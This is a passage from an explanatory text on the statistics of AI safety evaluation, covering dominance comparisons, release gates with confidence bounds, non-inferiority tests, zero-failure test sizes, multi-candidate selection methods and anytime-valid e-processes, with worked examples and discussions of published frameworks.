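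The plain version needs a very large amount of data, because its error shrinks only as n^(−1/d) for n responses and d metrics. With nine metrics, halving the error would take 512 times as many responses. Rioux and colleagues add a penalty that smooths the matching, which reduces this to about four times as many, the same as for an ordinary average. However, the test then measures a smoothed approximation to dominance. It also assumes that responses are independent and that scores don't have very heavy tails, and the second assumption is a poor fit for a method meant to detect rare disasters.

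They tested it on the same 12 models, using nine quality metrics and between 100 and 5,000 responses. Its ranking agreed with the ChatGPT-based ranking more closely than the rankings from either kind of portfolio did, although the simple portfolio was only a little behind. This is some evidence that the dependence between metrics carries information, but the experiment didn't measure safety, and the ranking used for comparison was itself produced with a language model.

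### Mixing grades with measurements

Severity grades such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe" have an order but no natural distances. Second-order dominance needs distances, so an evaluator has to invent them. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, avoid this by considering every reasonable way of turning a set of scores into one number. A function u is reasonable if it never falls when all the metrics improve, and if it respects the size of differences on those metrics where size has a meaning. Model X then dominates Y if

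average of u(X's scores) ≥ average of u(Y's scores), for every reasonable u

A linear program can check this by finding the u least favourable to X. If X's average is still at least as high under that u, X dominates. Because the comparison involves only two models, adding a third can't change the result.

The significance test shuffles which model produced which results and counts how often the shuffled data favour X as strongly as the real data do. Jansen and colleagues applied it to eight conventional classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), with three metrics on 16 data sets. In the sample, gradient-boosted trees dominated all seven others. Plain first-order dominance, which treats the metrics as mere orderings, left only two comparable pairs. The significance test was much less decisive and found one significant pair at the 5% level, before any correction. Ignoring functions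 u that are nearly flat between different results raised the number of significant pairs to 15.

*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) collects the models that no other model dominates in this sense into a front. The front is never larger than the set left by ordinary dominance, if ordinary dominance requires a rival to win on every metric and every data set. But it can keep a model that a comparison of averages would drop, because better averages alone don't establish this kind of dominance. To show that a model belongs on the front, the analyst has to reject the hypothesis that a rival dominates it, and do so for every rival.

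Seven classifiers were compared on 80 data sets, with accuracy recorded as a number and two running times as grades. Three of the seven were on the front in the sample. The test supported a place on the front for a fourth, the support vector machine, only within a smaller group of five classifiers. That result would hold even if up to seven of the 80 data sets had come from an unrelated source.

Language-model text gave a more fragile result. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) compared human writing with five ways of generating text from Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from 2024. It used 50 prompts, one automatic quality score and two sets of human ratings from 1 to 5. Human writing's place on the front was statistically significant, and this result would hold if one prompt were unrepresentative, but not if two were. All of these comparisons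 require measuring every metric on the same prompts or data sets, and the basic test assumes that those are independent draws from one population.

### A use in safety training

The clearest evidence that averages and tails can disagree on safety comes from training, not from model selection. Safe RLHF is a method that trains a model to be helpful while keeping its average harm cost, as estimated by a second model, below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the limit on the average with a requirement based on first-order dominance over the starting model. They also tried versions that weight some parts of the cost distribution more heavily, using

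weighted cost = ∫ w(q) Q(q) dq

Equal weights w give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst responses gives the CVaR.

With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, the CVaR version gave safe responses to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its tail cost lower, and both gaps were more than four times the standard deviation across three training runs. A buyer's choice would therefore depend on whether they compared average or tail cost. But the cost model used in training also graded these responses. On HarmBench, with a separate AI judge, the CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

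The training requirement is also weaker than dominance. It rewards improvement in some parts of the distribution but does not directly forbid deterioration in others, and weighted cost is guaranteed to fall only if no part ends up worse.

### Pass-or-fail scores and rare failures

Most safety benchmarks record only whether a response passed. If every score is 0 or 1, the failure rate determines the whole distribution, and the model with the lower rate dominates at both first and second order. Without the severity ratings, a buyer who compared models by stochastic dominance on each metric would learn nothing beyond what the failure rates show. IBM's first test also assumes continuous scores, and scores that are nearly all zero violate that assumption.

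Severity ratings supply the missing information, but a small test provides little of it. B's advantage over A in the tail is based on four responses, and if both models were equally likely to produce such responses, all four would come from the same model about one time in eight. Mean severity is also noisier than the failure rate. For A, the standard error of mean severity is 45% of the estimate, compared with 35% for the failure rate. A kind of failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses has only a 33% chance of appearing in 400 independent cases, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 cases.

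Recording only one answer per request also hides part of the tail. If a model fails on a given request with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in k answers is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 1% and k = 100, that chance is 63%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) found that tests using only the model's most likely answer can substantially understate this risk, and that the share of risk they miss tended to be larger in more capable models.

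A buyer with only a few severity grades can get most of the benefit of first-order dominance with simpler tools. First-order dominance then amounts to ordinary dominance across several failure rates, one for failures at or above each grade. The rate of severe failures, for example, is 1% for A, 0% for B and 1% for C. The buyer can put a confidence interval around each rate and set a much lower limit for severe failures than for failures overall.

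## Setting a limit for each metric

The buyer in the three-model example has set a limit for each metric. Under a release gate, the buyer deploys a model only if it meets every limit, so a good result on one metric can't make up for missing the limit on another. The gate separates models that are safe enough from those that are not. Several models may pass, or none, and the gate doesn't identify the safest one.

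The main argument for a gate is that a low failure rate on one hazard should not excuse a high rate on another. Suppose a model G complied with 9% of harmful requests but failed only 1% of the time on each of the other two metrics. With equal weights, its index would be 3.67%, better than B's 4.00%. Different weights could put B ahead, but any weighted average lets a low rate on one metric make up for a somewhat higher rate on another. A gate excludes G because 9% is above the 5% limit.

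*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing assistant built on a language model. Each build had to meet five limits, covering task success, memory of earlier turns, speed, safety and the citing of sources. In 38 evaluation runs, the gate rejected two builds outright as severe regressions. Without the limit on citing sources, it would have let both through.

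A gate can also put the burden of proof on the developer. The tests used for ranking start by assuming that two models are equally safe, so a small test usually finds no difference. If a gate instead starts by assuming that a model exceeds the limit, the model will usually be held back after a small test. This seems the better default for safety because a developer then gains nothing by testing too little.

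### Passing on the upper bound

Comparing the observed rate with the limit doesn't achieve this. With 400 cases, a model whose true rate of harmful compliance was exactly 5% would have a slightly better than even chance of an observed rate of 5% or less. Even a model with a true rate of 6% would pass almost one time in four.

The stricter approach tests the hypothesis that the true rate is at or above the limit, and releases the model only if the results reject it. In practice, this means computing an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a chosen confidence level, and checking that it is below the limit. For x failures in n independent cases, the exact 95% bound is the rate p at which

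P(x or fewer failures in n cases) = 0.05

At any higher rate, so few failures would be even less likely. This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval. It doesn't rely on the normal approximation, so it still works when failures are rare. These are the observed rates in the example, with the upper bounds in brackets:

| Metric | Limit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 5% | 2.0% (3.6%) | 3.0% (4.8%) | 3.5% (5.4%) |
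| Prompt-injection success | 8% | 6.0% (8.3%) | 4.0% (6.0%) | 7.0% (9.5%) |
| False refusals | 12% | 9.0% (11.7%) | 5.0% (7.2%) | 9.5% (12.3%) |

All three models meet every limit on their observed rates, but only B does on its upper bounds. C's upper bounds exceed every limit, and A's exceed only the one for prompt injection, by 0.3 points.

A may be safe enough, but 400 cases are too few to show it. If A's true rate is 6%, a new test with roughly 1,050 cases would have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the limit. If C's true rate is 7%, it would need about 4,400 cases for the same chance on this metric, because 7% is closer to the limit.

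B passes narrowly, with 12 failures in 400 cases, the most a model can have while keeping its bound within the 5% limit. That bound accounts only for sampling noise. If the scorer overlooked one harmful answer in ten, B's bound would rise to about 5.4% and B would fail. If the prompt-injection cases were ten wordings each of 40 attacks, as in the earlier example of related cases, B's bound on that metric would exceed 8% and no model would pass.

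The buyer can add a limit for severe failures in the same way. In the severity ratings used earlier, A and C each gave four severe answers to harmful requests and B gave none. The upper bound on the rate of severe answers is 0.75% for B and 2.3% for both A and C, so with a limit of 1%, B would again be the only system to pass.

### Why several limits need no correction

Testing three metrics at the 5% level looks like the situation that called for Bonferroni's or Holm's correction when ranking models. But a gate needs no such correction. Suppose a model exceeds the limit on at least one metric, and call that metric j. The gate releases the model only if it passes every test, so

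P(release) = P(all tests pass) ≤ P(test j passes) ≤ α

The first inequality holds because a model can't be more likely to pass all the tests than to pass one of them. The second holds because a test at level α wrongly passes a model with probability at most α. So testing each metric at 5% keeps the chance of releasing a model that breaks any limit to at most 5%, regardless of how many metrics there are or how they are correlated.

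This is the intersection-union test used earlier to establish dominance. Extra tests raise the chance of a false finding in a ranking, but in a gate they give more chances to catch an unsafe model, so the buyer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. Bonferroni's correction would be too strict here. It would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and B would fail because its p-value for harmful compliance is 0.037.

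The general proof comes from quality control. Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980; published as an article in 1982) considers products that have to meet several standards at once. One example is upholstery fabric, for which the American Society for Testing and Materials listed nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Some of these properties are continuous measurements, others are pass-or-fail counts, and many are probably correlated. Berger pointed out that a realistic joint model of all nine would be very hard to build, while testing each one is easy. Safety metrics are a similar mix of measurements and counts.

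Berger also showed that the error rate can't be lower than α in general. The worst case is a product that only just fails one standard and is excellent on all the others, since it passes the other tests almost every time. A product that fails several standards is much less likely to pass every test. For example, a model exactly at the limit on three independent metrics would pass all three tests about once in 8,000 attempts.

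The guarantee covers one test of one model. A developer who screens many candidates and releases whichever one passes needs a further correction.

### What several limits cost a good model

The price of requiring every test to pass is paid in power. Suppose a model is truly safe enough on five metrics, and each test is large enough to give it an 80% chance of passing. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all five is

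0.8⁵ = 0.33

The gate would therefore hold back a good model two times out of three. With three metrics the chance of release is 51%, and with ten it is 11%. Positive correlation between the results raises these chances, because a model that passes one test is then more likely to pass the next.

In the example, a model needs a true rate of about 2.5%, half the limit, to have an 80% chance of passing the harmful-compliance test. A model with a true rate of 4% is within the limit but would pass less than one time in five. If B's true rates equaled its observed rates, it would pass all three tests only slightly more than half the time.

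Larger tests make a good model less likely to fail by chance. To give a good model at least an 80% chance of passing all five tests, the evaluator can allow a 4% chance of failure on each, which keeps the chance of failing any of them to at most 20%. Raising the power of each test from 80% to 96% takes almost twice as many cases. Loosening the confidence level instead would admit more unsafe models. A buyer who can't afford larger tests should expect some good models to fail, and should treat a narrow failure as a reason to retest with more cases.

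### Replacing a model already in use

A developer replacing an existing model may care less about an absolute limit than about whether the new one is worse. Proving that it is no worse at all is impossible with a finite test if the two are equally safe. A non-inferiority test therefore allows a margin, which is the largest worsening the decision-maker will accept. The new model passes if

upper confidence bound for (new rate − current rate) < margin

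Suppose C is the current model, B is its proposed replacement, and the margin is one point on every metric. B passes on prompt injection and false refusals but fails on harmful compliance, because the upper bound for the difference is the 1.6 points mentioned earlier. If both models had a true rate of 3%, B would need about 3,600 cases per model to have an 80% chance of passing, or about 1,800 if the results on shared cases had a correlation of 0.5.

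This kind of test is common in A/B testing, in which a company gives a changed product to a random group of users and compares them with other users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule. At its core, Spotify releases a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. For example, the success metric might be minutes of music played and the guardrail minutes of podcasts played, so that a gain in music listening doesn't come with too large a drop in podcast listening.

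The correction for false positives depends on the number of success metrics, not the number of guardrails. A change meets the first part of the rule if it improves any one success metric, so each extra success metric gives a useless change another chance to look good. With S success metrics, each has to be tested at α/S. The guardrails must all pass, so by Berger's argument each can be tested at the full α.

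Power works the other way round. If β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good change and there are G guardrails, each test should be designed for a power of

1 − β/(G + 1)

The extra one in the denominator counts the success metrics, which together form a single requirement. For example, a developer might claim that a new model improves on at least one of four capability benchmarks without becoming worse on any of ten safety metrics. Each capability test would use a 1.25% significance level and each safety test would use 5%. For an overall power of 80%, each test would need 98% power, which takes more than twice as many cases as 80% power.

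Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the rule with five success metrics and five guardrails, along with extra checks for harm to users and faults in the experiment. When the change was a real improvement and all the metrics were independent, a design with no corrections released it 26% of the time. Correcting the significance levels alone raised this to 32%, and correcting the power as well raised it to 86%, above the target of 80%. The correction for success metrics also reduced mistaken releases. In one setting where the change had no effect, the uncorrected design released it 11% of the time and the corrected design 4.5%, against a target of 5%.

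A developer in a hurry has a reason to set a wide margin, but with a large test, that lets a model pass as non-inferior even when it is significantly worse than its predecessor. Spotify therefore also checks every guardrail for a significant deterioration, and blocks the release if it finds one, even if the non-inferiority test passes. Schultzberg and colleagues note that this check is weak on its own, because failing to detect a deterioration is not evidence that none occurred. They also warn that experimenters leave out guardrails that would require too large a sample. If those metrics still influence the decision informally, leaving them out of the rule hides the risk without reducing it.

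Margins can also add up. If each of five successive models is allowed to be one point worse than the last, the fifth could be five points worse than the original model. An absolute limit prevents this, so a sensible test for replacement models uses both a margin and an absolute limit.

### Tests with no failures

For the gravest harms, a gate may allow no failures in the test at all. The required number of cases then follows from a short calculation. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with confidence 1 − α that the rate is below p, this chance must be no greater than α, which gives

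n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. At 95% confidence, the number of cases is roughly three divided by the limit.

| Limit | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) applied such a test to a system that reads written requirements for machinery and decides which sensor reading to use and with which sign. A small language model proposes answers, and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to release them. The limit for wrong releases was set at 5% before the test cases were written. None of the 83 released answers was wrong, which gives an upper bound of 3.5% on the rate of wrong releases. In later tests on other material, one of 146 releases was wrong, which is compatible with the bound.

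A test that allows no failures needs few cases, but good models often fail it. A model whose true rate is 2.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 59 cases without a failure. The 400-case test that allows up to 12 failures gives the same protection against models at the 5% limit, and this model passes it about 80% of the time. The longer test is usually the better choice for an evaluator who can run it.

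For catastrophic harms, even a very low limit may be too high. If a service received a million requests a day that could lead to such a harm, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about ten failures a day. Confirming a rate that low takes about 300,000 independent test cases without a failure, so ten variants of each of 30,000 attacks would probably not be enough. The cases must also resemble real use, where attackers choose their requests deliberately and can repeat whatever works.

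Testing safeguards one layer at a time may not reduce the number of requests an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of requests and a filter misses 1% of dangerous answers. If these failures are independent, only 1 in 10,000 requests would get a dangerous answer past the filter. Each 1% rate looks easy to test, but the evaluator has to test the filter on dangerous answers that this model actually gives, because those may be the ones the filter also misses. Collecting 299 of them would take about 30,000 requests, about as many as a direct test of the whole system.

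A benchmark of ordinary size can reveal that a model is clearly unsafe, but it can't show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. The case for releasing a model therefore has to rest partly on other evidence, such as tests of whether the model is capable of helping to cause such harm at all.

### A statistical gate in simulation

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare measurement of how often a gate makes mistakes. Protom, an Italian consulting firm, uses AGO to decide whether clients should release new versions of systems that answer questions from their own documents. Its test sets often have only tens or a few hundred cases. AGO doesn't count missing evidence as a pass, so if a metric could not be measured, it sends the case to a person or reports that no evaluation is possible.

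The statistical part compares the share of cases that the old and new versions pass. Starting from a flat prior, it uses the results to form a probability distribution for each version's true pass rate, and then computes

regression risk = P(new pass rate < old pass rate − 3 points, given the data)

AGO blocks the new version if the risk is 80% or more. In the stricter of two settings, a person reviews it if the risk is between 40% and 80%, and AGO promotes it if the risk is below 40%.

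Zeloni and colleagues compared this with a naive gate that promotes a new version unless its observed pass rate is more than three points below the old one's. They simulated tests of 20 to 200 cases, 1,000 times for each size. When the new version was truly five points worse, the naive gate promoted it 29% to 42% of the time, and the stricter AGO setting promoted it 22% to 35% of the time.

The improvement is modest because AGO's stricter setting still promotes a version when the estimated chance of a meaningful regression is 39%. That threshold is far too loose to make the developer show that the new version is safe. A conventional non-inferiority test would require that chance to be below about 5%. The last column of this table gives the estimated effect of such a rule for tests of 200 cases, using a normal approximation.

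| True change in pass rate | Naive gate promotes | AGO promotes | Risk must be below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29% | 22% | about 1% |
| None | 82% | 76% | about 22% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | about 83% |

The 5% rule would stop nearly all of the worsened versions, but it would also hold back most of the unchanged ones and one in six of the improved ones. With 20 cases, it would promote only about a fifth of the improved versions. AGO's more lenient setting, which starts review at 50% risk, promoted 30% to 44% of the worsened versions. That is about as many as the naive gate promoted, because the risk passes 50% at roughly the point where the observed drop reaches three points. Replacing a point estimate with a probability therefore adds little protection unless the threshold also changes.

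AGO treats the two versions' results as independent even when both answered the same questions. Zeloni and colleagues accept this because it usually overstates the uncertainty, which leads to more reviews. A paired comparison would pass more good versions with the same level of protection.

They also examined the AI judges that supply many of the pass-or-fail labels. On 1,200 answers, a cheap judge was barely better than chance at detecting claims that the documents didn't support, although its output was always well formed and its explanations were plausible. Protom therefore requires each judge to be compared with human labels on each new client's material before its score can block a release.

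### Limits in current practice

Gates that compare observed rates with limits are easy to find. Maiorano describes one that promotes a build if its safety pass rate is at least 95%, without requiring a confidence bound. Its largest question set had 133 scenarios. Even if all of them had tested safety, a build could have failed six and still been promoted, while an upper-bound gate would have allowed only two failures.

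AI developers' own safety frameworks sometimes set numerical limits. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had two, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. As quoted there, neither limit includes a confidence level. With 400 restricted queries, a model could answer 19 and meet the first limit if only its observed rate counted, but it could answer no more than 12 if the upper bound had to meet the limit.

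The post mainly objects that a model could meet both limits and still be unsafe. It also criticises xAI for writing that the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concerns given the model's intended use, although the criterion had no exception for intended use. A confidence bound would not help with either problem.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, makes safety evaluations a precondition for public release. Its rules for accepting risk contain no numerical limit or confidence level. They call for "appropriate safety margins" and base the final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence, including how reliable the evaluations were. One company's framework can't stand for the whole industry, but it shows that a developer can commit itself to a gate without committing itself to a standard of proof.

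The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also works as a gate. Developers who sign it agree to set criteria for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and to proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The criteria are normally measurable tiers, defined mainly by the model's capabilities. Developers must apply them with a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The measure that requires this margin gives no confidence level, although developers must justify their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office.

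There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, because the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. A 95% confidence bound would not cover these, since it accounts only for sampling noise. But a developer could state a confidence level for the sampling noise and add a further margin for everything else. Without a stated level, two developers with the same test results can reach opposite decisions, and an outsider has no standard for judging whether 60 clean cases were enough.

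The Code also has something close to a non-inferiority rule. A new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved reference model for a given risk if, among other conditions, its scores on relevant benchmarks, where higher scores mean more dangerous capabilities, are no higher "within a negligible margin of error". The Code doesn't put a number on "negligible", but it requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. How developers interpret those words matters because a model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk.

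## Finding a model that meets every limit among many candidates

A developer rarely puts just one model through a release gate. Training produces many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and each can run with different system prompts and filter settings. A developer who tests them all and ships one that passes will sometimes ship a lucky failure. If each of N unacceptable candidates has a 5% chance of passing, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

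1 − 0.95^N

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% among the candidates, but it also makes the test harder for a good model to pass. The last two columns below show the correction applied to the example's harmful-compliance test, which has 400 cases and a limit of 5%.

| Candidates | Chance that a bad one passes, uncorrected | Failures allowed after correction | Chance that a model with a true rate of 2.5% passes |
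|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12 | 79% |
| 3 | 14% | 10 | 58% |
| 10 | 40% | 9 | 46% |
| 50 | 92% | 7 | 22% |

Checkpoints of one model tend to fail on the same cases, so the real chance of a false pass is usually lower than the figure in the second column, though the developer seldom knows by how much.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice among candidates as a set of hypothesis tests. They developed the method to tune thresholds in image classifiers and object detectors, but it works for any list of candidates:

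1. For each candidate and metric, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the true failure rate exceeds the limit.
2. Give each candidate the largest of its p-values.
3. Apply a correction across candidates that keeps the family-wise error rate at the chosen level, such as 5%. The candidates that pass form the certified set.
4. Deploy any candidate in the certified set, or none if it is empty.

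The second step is the intersection-union test that an ordinary gate uses, so the developer needs to correct for the number of candidates but not the number of metrics. With probability at least 95%, every candidate in the certified set meets every limit. Because this guarantee covers the whole set at once, the developer can use the same results to choose within it, for instance by taking the candidate with the fewest false refusals. That candidate's observed rate of false refusals will still be lower than its true rate on average, because of the winner's curse.

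In the three-model example, the largest p-values are 0.08 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.26 for C. Bonferroni's threshold for three candidates is 0.017, so none passes. B's upper bound on harmful compliance has to hold with 98.3% confidence instead of 95%, which raises it from 4.8% to 5.4%. No model passes under Holm's correction either.

B would have passed with exactly the same responses if the buyer had tested it alone. It fails here because the buyer would have accepted any of the three models, which created three chances for one to pass by luck. The correction accounts for the two extra chances by holding B to a stricter standard, even though the other two models were weaker.

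### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing lets the developer test each candidate at the full 5% level. The developer puts the candidates in order before seeing the test results, tests them in that order, and stops at the first failure. All the candidates that passed are certified.

No correction for the number of candidates is necessary, because the procedure can't certify any unacceptable candidate without certifying the first unacceptable one in the order. It reaches later candidates only if that one passes. The chance that the first unacceptable candidate passes is at most 5%, however long the list is.

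If the buyer's order is B, A, C, then B passes with a p-value of 0.04, A fails with 0.08, and the test stops with B certified. If A comes first, the test stops immediately and certifies nothing. A bad order reduces the test's power but doesn't weaken its guarantee. The order has to come from information other than the 400 test results, such as a pilot test or an earlier benchmark. A buyer who put B first after seeing the results would be testing the best of three without a correction.

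Some candidates have a natural order. A stricter filter lets through fewer harmful answers, so a developer can start with the strictest setting and loosen it until a setting fails the test. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses such a scan, with the order registered in advance, to decide which language-model outputs to release. But if there is also a limit on false refusals, the strictest filter would probably exceed it and end the test at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points along the order and divide the error level among them. With a total error level of 5%, five starting points would each get 1%.

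### Pareto Testing

*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* gives a way to find an order when there are several limits and no obvious place to start:

1. Split the test cases into two parts.
2. On the first part, estimate every metric for every candidate, including any that have no limit but that the developer wants to improve, such as cost.
3. Keep only the undominated candidates.
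4. Compute each one's largest p-value on the first part, and order the candidates from smallest to largest.
5. On the second part, test them in that order at the full level and stop at the first failure.
6. Among those that passed, choose the best on the metrics without limits.

The order depends only on the first part, so the results on the second part are still a fair test. If the first part is small or misleading, the developer may certify fewer candidates, but the error guarantee still holds.

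The 2022 experiments, now mainly of historical interest, used BERT-base, a 2018 language model, on five text-classification tasks. The aim was to choose, from 6,480 combinations of settings, one that skipped as much computation as possible while limiting the loss of accuracy. Bonferroni's threshold for that many candidates, at the 10% error level used, would be about 0.000015. Pareto Testing found settings that skipped more computation, on every task and at every limit, than the other methods with a guarantee did. On the task examined most closely, settings chosen without a correction broke the accuracy limit more than the permitted 10% of the time.

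Splitting the data weakens the test when there is little of it. If the buyer in the example used half of the 400 cases to set the order, 200 would remain for the test, and a model could have at most four harmful compliance failures and still pass. At its observed rate of 3%, B would have six and fail. The buyer would do better to keep all 400 for the test and run a separate pilot to set the order.

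Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, pointed out a different inefficiency, which is that many undominated candidates are irrelevant because they either have little chance of meeting the limits or meet them easily but perform badly otherwise. Their version concentrates the search on candidates likely to pass narrowly, which matters when each candidate requires retraining a model.

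*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reviews these methods and shows what can happen when a developer controls only one of two limits. In its example, a wireless network must keep average delays for two classes of traffic below 10 and 12 milliseconds. When settings were certified on the first limit alone, the chosen setting broke the second in 83% of runs, and certifying on the second alone broke the first in 87%. Pareto Testing controlled both delays.

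They also describe their own 2025 extension, which arranges the candidates in a branching graph instead of a single line, so that one failure rules out only the candidates below it. They applied it to 100 prompts for classifying film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, looking for the shortest prompt with an error rate of at most 20%. They based the graph partly on another language model's predictions of which prompts would be more reliable. The extension found shorter prompts than Learn then Test or Pareto Testing.

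However, the extension controls only the false discovery rate, which is a weak guarantee for a developer who will deploy just one candidate. Suppose certified sets always contained nine good prompts and one bad one, giving a false discovery rate of 10%. If the bad prompt were always the shortest, a developer who picked the shortest would deploy a bad prompt every time.

### Certifying safety filters

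In November 2026, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues applied this approach to safety in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. Their filters are general-purpose language models that read an input or a response and decide whether to block it. The developer can adjust only the filter's system prompt. The researchers limited the share of attacks that the filter misses and, within that limit, aimed to let through as much harmless material as possible.

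Their first method generates 20 prompts from training data, tests them on separate cases with a Bonferroni correction, and picks the certified prompt that passes the most harmless inputs. They tried it with two filter models, two sets of prompt-injection attacks and miss-rate limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, at 90% confidence. In four of the 12 combinations, it certified no prompt. In the other eight, the chosen prompt's miss rate on fresh test data was within the limit. Prompts from conventional optimisers, which maximise average performance, often missed far more. On one set of attacks, two of these prompts missed 33% and 37% of the attacks.

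If no prompt passes, all 20 may have fallen short, or the test may have been too small to show that one was good enough. Using the test results to write better prompts, the natural next step, creates a new problem.

### Reusing the test set

Bonferroni's correction for 20 prompts works because the developer fixed all 20 before testing them. If the developer instead reads the attacks that got through, rewrites the prompt to catch them, and tests it on the same cases, the new prompt is fitted to those cases. In the extreme, a filter that memorised 400 test attacks would catch them all and might miss every other attack. Correcting for 21 prompts instead of 20 doesn't fix this, because the developer used the test results to write the 21st.

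Reuse does more harm the more the developer learns from each test. A developer learns least from a pass-or-fail result, more from exact scores, and most from individual failures. If the developer learns only that a candidate failed, and stops at the first pass, each failure leads to the same next candidate. The sequence is then effectively fixed in advance, so a Bonferroni correction for the maximum number of attempts is enough.

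Jawad and colleagues' second method builds on this idea. It rewrites prompts over 20 rounds, using only failures from the training data, and consults the protected test cases through a procedure called Guess-and-Check. The procedure first computes an upper bound on the miss rate from the training data. If the bound is above the limit, it rejects the prompt without consulting the protected cases. Otherwise it checks whether the protected cases support the bound. If they do, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. If they don't, the search receives a rounded estimate, which counts against a fixed budget. The search ends when the budget runs out.

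This method certified a prompt in all 12 combinations, but it can be very conservative. With GPT-4o-mini as the filter and a limit of 10%, its prompt let through only 58% of the harmless inputs on one dataset, while the first method's prompt let through 84%. A developer who can collect fresh test cases after each round of improvements can use a simpler method, but must still correct for the number of attempts.

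### Looking at the results as they arrive

Testing one candidate repeatedly on a growing set of cases also makes it more likely to pass by chance. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful compliance is exactly 5%, and the developer checks the exact upper bound after 100, 200, 300 and 400 cases, stopping if it falls below the limit. The model passes at one of the four checks about 8.4% of the time, compared with less than 4% for a single check at 400. Checking more often raises the probability further. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value without end is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

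An anytime-valid test avoids this by replacing the p-value with an e-process. This is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the hypothesis under test is true, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever point the evaluator decides to stop. Ville's inequality then limits how often it can become large:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

At the 5% level, the evaluator can check after every case and reject the hypothesis as soon as the e-process reaches 20.

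One way to build an e-process is to treat it as the capital of a gambler who bets that the model is safe enough. Farzaneh and Simeone give a version that multiplies the capital after each case by

1 + μ(L − s)

where L is the limit, s is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and μ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/(1 − L). The gambler can change μ over time but must set it before seeing the next result. If the true failure rate is at or above L, the bet has no positive expected return, so the capital is unlikely to grow twentyfold.

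With a limit of 5% and μ = 0.42, each pass multiplies the capital by about 1.02 and each failure multiplies it by 0.6. B's 388 passes and 12 failures raise the capital from 1 to about 7, short of the 20 needed to pass, and no other constant bet would do noticeably better. At the same failure rate, B would need roughly 610 cases to reach 20. The test requires more cases because it allows stopping at any time. This option benefits models that are much safer than the limit requires. With the same bet, a model that failed 1% of the time would typically reach 20 after about 190 cases, fewer than half of the planned 400.

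A model that has to meet several limits needs enough evidence on each, so its combined e-value is the smallest of the separate ones. Farzaneh and Simeone describe adaptive Learn-then-Test, a 2024 method that uses e-processes to choose among many candidates. It updates the evidence after each round, tests the most promising candidates in the next, and stops once it has certified as many as the developer asked for. It suits a developer who pays for every test run. The usual correction for testing multiple candidates still applies.

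### How many test cases this saves

Several papers from 2026 report large savings from anytime-valid methods, although they measure different things. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* compares models over repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its method settled 41 of the 45 pairs among ten open models after two complete runs. The fastest alternative with the same guarantee needed six runs, so the method saved two thirds of the queries.

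The rankings also showed why repeated runs can be necessary. In nine of the 20 runs, the order differed from the order over all 20, always among three closely matched models. The method supports claims only about the problems in the benchmark.

*CELEUS* (2026) reduces the number of responses that need a label. It predicts which test cases in a large pool would be most informative to label and uses predicted scores for the rest. Each new label also corrects for errors in the predictions. It reached a chosen precision with 54% to 62% fewer labelled cases than existing methods. The model under test still has to answer every case in the pool, so the saving matters most when people do the labelling.

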